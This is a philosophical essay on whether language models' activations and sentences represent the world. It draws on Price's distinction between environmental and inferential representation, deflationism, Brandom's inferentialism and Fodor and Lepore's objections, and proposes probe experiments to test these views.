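The philosopher Huw Price thinks that the word "representation" covers two different things. In *Two Readings of Representationalism*, he starts from a child's puzzle book in which stickers of an opera house, a bridge and a koala belong on matching shapes in a picture. Many philosophers treat true statements as the stickers and the world described by science as the picture. They struggle to place statements about morality or probability, which don't seem to match any physical fact. Price recommends giving up the matching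 and explaining instead how statements get their shapes.

A fuel gauge represents the level in a tank because the needle moves with the fuel. Price calls this e-representation, where "e" stands for "environmental" or "externalist". A state can also represent something because of its role in a system of reasoning, which Price calls i-representation, for "internalist" or "inferential". A thing can have either kind without the other:

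| | Varies with the environment? | Has a role in reasoning? |
|---|---|---|
| The needle of a fuel gauge | yes | no |
| The statement "The tank is half full" | usually | yes |
| The statement "Torture is indefensible" | many philosophers think not | yes |

A stuck gauge and a false assertion also go wrong in different ways. The gauge's reading no longer covaries with what it measures, while the assertion breaks a norm that people accept when they exchange reasons. We can't understand this norm apart from that practice, just as we can't understand winning at chess apart from the game. Price thinks philosophers confuse these two kinds of error and so mistake covariation for truth.

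On this view, a probe could show that a model's activations vary with the facts without finding anything that explains what the model's words mean. But most probe experiments don't test whether activations vary with the facts in the way a gauge's needle varies with the fuel level, because their datasets change the sentences while the facts stay the same. A closer test would keep the sentence and change the fact. For example, "The United Kingdom has a king" was false in 2021 and true in 2023, so researchers could compare its probe score in models trained on text from before and after the change.

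If the facts changed, a probe's score would probably change too, but through the training text, since false training documents were enough to change the scores in the *Believe It or Not* experiments. Any covariation between the scores and the world therefore depends on writers keeping up with events. This dependence doesn't rule out e-representation, since a fuel gauge also works through intermediate parts, but it makes the covariation easy to disrupt.

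In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton applies Price's distinction to what language models write. When a model writes "The capital of France is Paris", the sentence supports "Paris is in France" and rules out "Lyon is the capital", and the model can adjust when a user corrects it. Leighton counts this as i-representation.

Leighton distinguishes two kinds of e-representation to ask whether such a sentence is also about the world. A thermometer works automatically, even if nobody reads it. A map of Pittsburgh stays the same when the city builds a new street, so people have to revise it. Leighton calls the map's kind symbolic. It requires a practice in which people can challenge a claim, observation can count against it, and those who made it must withdraw it if it proves wrong. Some philosophers think a sentence also needs a speaker's intentions or the right causal history. Leighton leaves this open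 and concludes that whether a model's sentences are about the world depends on which theory of meaning we adopt.

The activations that a probe reads fit neither of Leighton's categories well. If a treaty gave Lyon to Japan, a model trained before the treaty would still compute the same activation for "Lyon is in France". The activation is therefore more like a map, which stays the same when the world changes, than a thermometer. But people don't challenge activations in conversation or expect anyone to withdraw them, so Leighton's conditions apply much more naturally to what the model writes.

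### What deflationism predicts

Deflationists hold that calling a sentence true adds nothing substantial to asserting it. They keep the word "true" because it is useful for generalizing. "Everything Anna wrote is true" replaces an open-ended list: if Anna wrote "Lyon is in France", then Lyon is in France; if Anna wrote "Bats can see", then bats can see; and so on. We need only the T-sentences to use the word this way.

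Deflationists can therefore accept Convention T, since it doesn't require reference to explain anything. They can even accept Tarski's clauses and treat "'Lyon' refers to Lyon" as just as trivial as a T-sentence. Price makes a similar point about the puzzle book. The matching game is easy if we may say that any true statement is true because things are as it states, and it becomes hard only when we limit which facts are allowed. Arai and Tsugawa present Tarski's definition as a formal version of the correspondence theory, but Tarski thought realists and idealists could both accept it.

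We can also describe a probe's success without the word "true". The probe gives "Lyon is in France" a high score, and Lyon is in France. It gives "Lyon is in Japan" a low score, and Lyon isn't in Japan. "The probe's scores match truth values" is a short way to state a long list of facts like these.

Marks and Tegmark's probes were trained on comparisons of numbers and then sorted statements about Spanish translations, so the high-scoring sentences in both sets must share something the probes can detect. Deflationists don't think the facts about numbers and the facts about Spanish share a hidden property that makes both sets of sentences true. But the model may treat the sentences alike by being ready to assert each of them. On a deflationist view, a truth probe can find only this readiness.

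If readiness to assert means what the model writes, the evidence is against this prediction. Li and colleagues' probes were much more accurate than their model's answers, and von Klinski and colleagues' retrained probe followed the facts even when the prompt called for a false answer. A deflationist can reply that a person ordered to lie still accepts the truth, and that a probe may find similar acceptance in a model. This revised prediction fits the results, but a representationalist who thinks truth directions mark beliefs would predict the same scores.

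Deflationism doesn't identify truth with acceptance, either. If a model accepts "Bats are blind", the sentence is still false, because bats aren't blind.

We can apply a T-sentence to "Lyon is in France" because we understand that sentence. An activation isn't a sentence in our language, so we have to decide that it means that Lyon is in France before we can call it true. Deflationists can't explain this meaning by the activation's truth condition without giving truth an explanatory role, which they deny it has. They therefore need another theory of what activations mean, and Brandom's account of inferential role could provide one.

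### Are language models anti-representational?

Arai and Tsugawa argue that inferentialism suits language models better than theories based on truth conditions. They focus on models trained only on text, which have contact with the world through their training data, human ratings of their answers, and conversation. People can alter all three. If someone replaced every "Apples are red" in the training data with "Apples are rainbow-colored", the model would probably come to believe it. Arai and Tsugawa conclude that nothing guarantees a representational relation between the model and the world.

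The *Believe It or Not* experiments support the prediction about apples, but the conclusion doesn't follow from that prediction. A child taught from doctored schoolbooks could come to believe the same thing, and we would normally call that a false belief about apples, not a state that represents nothing.

Their positive case compares parts of the transformer with the three parts of Brandom's theory:

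- Inference: models learn to go from "A is an apple" to "A is a fruit" from patterns in text, without anyone programming in rules of logic.
- Substitution: Arai and Tsugawa concede a mismatch here, since models don't find names by testing whether substitutions work in both directions. They suggest a possible link with attention heads that copy or suppress earlier words.
- Anaphora, the way words like "it" depend on earlier words: in "That pig is grunting, so it must be happy", one attention head of an older model called BERT connects "it" strongly with "that" and "pig".

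The evidence for anaphora comes from one sentence and one attention head, and representationalists also expect a model to work out what "it" refers to. The way a model learned an inference also doesn't settle what its words mean. Arai and Tsugawa themselves call for more empirical work.

Brandom's own theory also raises a problem for the comparison. For Brandom, part of the role of "red" is that people may apply it when they see something red, without inferring it from anything. Brandom uses the name "hyperinferentialism" for a theory that leaves out such links and uses only relations between sentences, and finds it extremely implausible for words like "red". Arai and Tsugawa acknowledge that text-only models may fit hyperinferentialism but not Brandom's own version. They think this doesn't affect their argument, because the argument can be extended to models that also process images. But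 Arai and Tsugawa argue that text-only models are anti-representational because those models lack perceptual inputs, and models that process images have such inputs.

Arai and Tsugawa also propose a consensus theory of truth for chatbots, on which the people and models who take part in a conversation settle what is correct. Human ratings play a large part in this. Raters compare two answers to a question, and a reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score than the other. The penalty during this training is

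−ln sigmoid(score of preferred answer − score of other answer)

If the two answers score 2 and 1, the penalty is 0.31 when the raters preferred the higher-scoring answer and 1.31 when they preferred the lower-scoring one. The formula doesn't depend on which answer is true. If raters preferred a fluent false answer to a clumsy true one, training would push the chatbot towards the false answer, and on the consensus theory that change would be right.

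This consequence is hard to accept, and it doesn't fit Brandom's account of copper well. What follows from calling a coin copper depends on copper's real melting point, even if everyone in the conversation is wrong about it. Price also describes truth as a standard outside any individual speaker. Both philosophers can explain truth by the norms of a practice without reducing it to what the participants currently prefer.

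Probes also find an internal difference between true and false sentences in models trained without human ratings, such as the base version of Llama-3.1-70B that Bao and colleagues tested. So the difference can't originate in the ratings, although they may affect which sentences a chatbot writes.

Arai and Tsugawa think that a model expresses a commitment to a claim when it writes that the claim is true. Leighton, who is also sympathetic to inferentialism, denies that current models can make commitments, because although they respond to correction, they may repeat the mistake after a reset, and they don't treat their earlier answers as claims to defend or withdraw. If Leighton is right, a truth direction can mark what a model is disposed to say, but not a commitment in Brandom's sense.

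### Interventions and reusable parts

Experiments on a model's internals don't conflict with inferentialism as such, though Arai and Tsugawa note that they seem to conflict with the later Wittgenstein, who was a major influence on Brandom and thought that science could not investigate meaning. When Schouten and colleagues intervened on a premise, the scores of statements that follow from it and of statements that conflict with it moved in opposite directions. Brandom explains content in terms of these two relations, consequence and incompatibility, so the experiment is very well suited to inferentialism.

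But irrelevant premises also changed the scores in that study. In Brandom's theory, an irrelevant premise supports nothing, so the model often made inferences it should not have made. An intervention shows only which inferences a model makes. To decide which are correct, researchers have to rely on their own judgment or on the practice of the people who wrote the text.

The separate states that Feng and Steinhardt found for names and attributes also fit inferentialism. When they replaced "France" with "Peru" in the model's activations, its answer about Alice changed to match. A representationalist can describe the edit as replacing a state that stands for France with one that stands for Peru, while an inferentialist can describe it as a substitution that changes what follows about Alice, and both descriptions predict the same answer.

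This is a strength of inferentialism, but it also means these experiments don't favour it over its rival. The experiments do count against one of Arai and Tsugawa's arguments. Early language models gave each word a single fixed vector, and simple sums of these vectors captured some relations between meanings. Transformers give "bank" different vectors in texts about rivers and money, and Arai and Tsugawa infer from this that such sums can't show how transformers combine meanings. But the binding vectors that Feng and Steinhardt added and subtracted show that an activation can depend on context and still contain a part that the model reuses elsewhere.

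### Brown cows and ripe apples

In *Brandom's Burdens* (2001), Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore raise the best-known objection to inferentialism. They begin by asking which inferences determine a word's meaning. Plausibly, anyone who understands "dog" can infer "animal". But Brandom also includes the inference from "Lightning is seen now" to "Thunder will be heard soon", which is good because of the weather, not because of any rule of language. If every such inference helps determine meaning, nobody fully grasps any concept.

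Brandom accepts that all the inferences count toward meaning but denies that this makes understanding impossible. The physicist Ernest Rutherford drew different conclusions from "electron" than we do, but we can still talk about the same particles as he did and work out what follows from a claim on his assumptions and on ours. Brandom compares this to two people who share a dance while taking different steps.

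Fodor and Lepore's other objection is that inferential roles don't combine in the right way. People understand sentences they have never met, and the usual explanation is that meaning is compositional, so the meanings of the words and their arrangement determine the meaning of the whole. Suppose brown cows are dangerous, though brown things and cows in general are not. From "Bess is a brown cow", we can then infer "Bess is dangerous". This inference is part of the role of "brown cow" but doesn't come from the role of "brown" or of "cow".

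Under Tarski's clauses, "Bess is a brown cow" is true if and only if Bess is brown and Bess is a cow. Whether Bess is dangerous isn't part of the truth condition. A theory on which every good inference is part of meaning can't exclude the inference from "brown cow" to "dangerous" as easily.

Brandom replies that we can begin with whole sentences and still explain new ones. We notice that some familiar sentences share a word, use substitution to work out what the word contributes, and then combine the contributions in new ways. He says this method is as powerful as standard compositional grammars. Some inferences do depend on combinations. For example, we can't infer that an apple is red just from its being ripe or just from its being a Macintosh, but we can from both together. Brandom regards this as a fact about language and warns against treating languages "as more compositional than they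 are". In *Do inferential roles compose?*, McCullagh also defends Brandom, arguing that an inferential theory can meet even Fodor and Lepore's strict requirement and still account for their examples.

Arai and Tsugawa use the example of brown cows to argue that language models are only partly compositional. They say that models learn "All bachelors are unmarried" and "Brown cows are dangerous" in the same way, from text, and that nothing in the training marks the first as true by definition. They are right about the training, but people also learn both kinds of sentence from other people. And a model that learns them in the same way may still judge "Bess is a brown cow" from "Bess is brown" and "Bess is a cow" alone. Researchers could test this by telling a model that Bess is brown and a cow, then varying only whether the prompt says brown cows are dangerous. If the model judges from those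 two sentences alone, its verdict on "Bess is a brown cow" should stay the same.

Fodor and Lepore also attack Brandom's definition of singular terms. Magdalen is an Oxford college, so "Father was at Magdalen" implies "Father was at Oxford", but not the reverse, although "Magdalen" and "Oxford" are both names. Brandom answers that the example would count against his definition only if the inference ran the same way in every sentence. It runs the other way when "Peter has never set foot in Oxford" implies "Peter has never set foot in Magdalen".

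Brandom's definition can pass the same test for predicates, even though negation reverses the implications between them. "Anna walks" implies "Anna moves", whereas "Anna does not move" implies "Anna does not walk". Brandom counts everything that remains after we remove the name as the predicate, so "does not walk" is a different predicate from "walks". This saves the definition, provided that we already know how to divide a sentence into a name and the rest. Brandom admits that ordinary sentences need some tidying first, and Fodor and Lepore think this brings in the grammar that the definition was meant to explain.

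In a later reply, Fodor and Lepore argue that the meanings of sentences don't determine the meanings of their words. "John loves Mary" keeps its meaning if "John" refers to Mary, "Mary" refers to John, and "loves" means "is loved by". This is the same kind of swap as the one between Paris and Tokyo. A representationalist concludes that Brandom's method leaves something out. An inferentialist can answer that the same inferences are good under both interpretations, so nothing is left to explain.

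### Whether a probe could decide

Truth probes and Brandom's theory both start with verdicts on whole sentences. But a probe's success doesn't favour his theory, because Brandom and representationalists agree that anything with a role in inference also represents something. They disagree about whether inferential role explains representation or the reverse, and finding both in a model wouldn't settle that.

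We could try to separate inference from reference by training a model on a large, consistent body of text about an invented country. A probe might find a direction that separates statements that fit the text from ones that don't, and interventions might show that the model draws the right conclusions from the statements. An inferentialist could count the model's states as meaningful because of these conclusions, while a causal theorist could agree about how the model would behave but deny that the names refer to anything.

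Part of Price's view is easier to test. He thinks all assertions share a role in reasoning, although they relate to the world in different ways. If models have a single state for accepting a claim, a probe trained on statements about cities should also separate moral claims that a model accepts, such as "Torture is indefensible", from ones it rejects. None of the probe experiments described above tests moral claims.

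If the probe worked on both moral and factual claims, its direction would probably not track only facts that a gauge could measure. That would fit Price's view, but a representationalist who believes in moral facts could accept it too. If the probe failed, the model might record moral and factual claims differently, and Price's idea that they share a common role would lose some support as an account of models. The idea could still be right about people, since Price's theory concerns human practices and doesn't require every model trained on human text to work the same way.

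Evidence about successful action might be a stronger challenge to Price. Suppose a model plans a route to Lyon, and interventions show that it succeeds only because the arrangement of its internal states matches that of the actual places. A representationalist would cite this match to explain both the model's success and what the states mean. Price could accept that the match explains the success but deny that it explains the meaning of "Lyon". He would then have to show that we can explain that meaning without the match. A representationalist would have to show that something similar explains the meaning of words like "seven" and "wrong", which don't name places.
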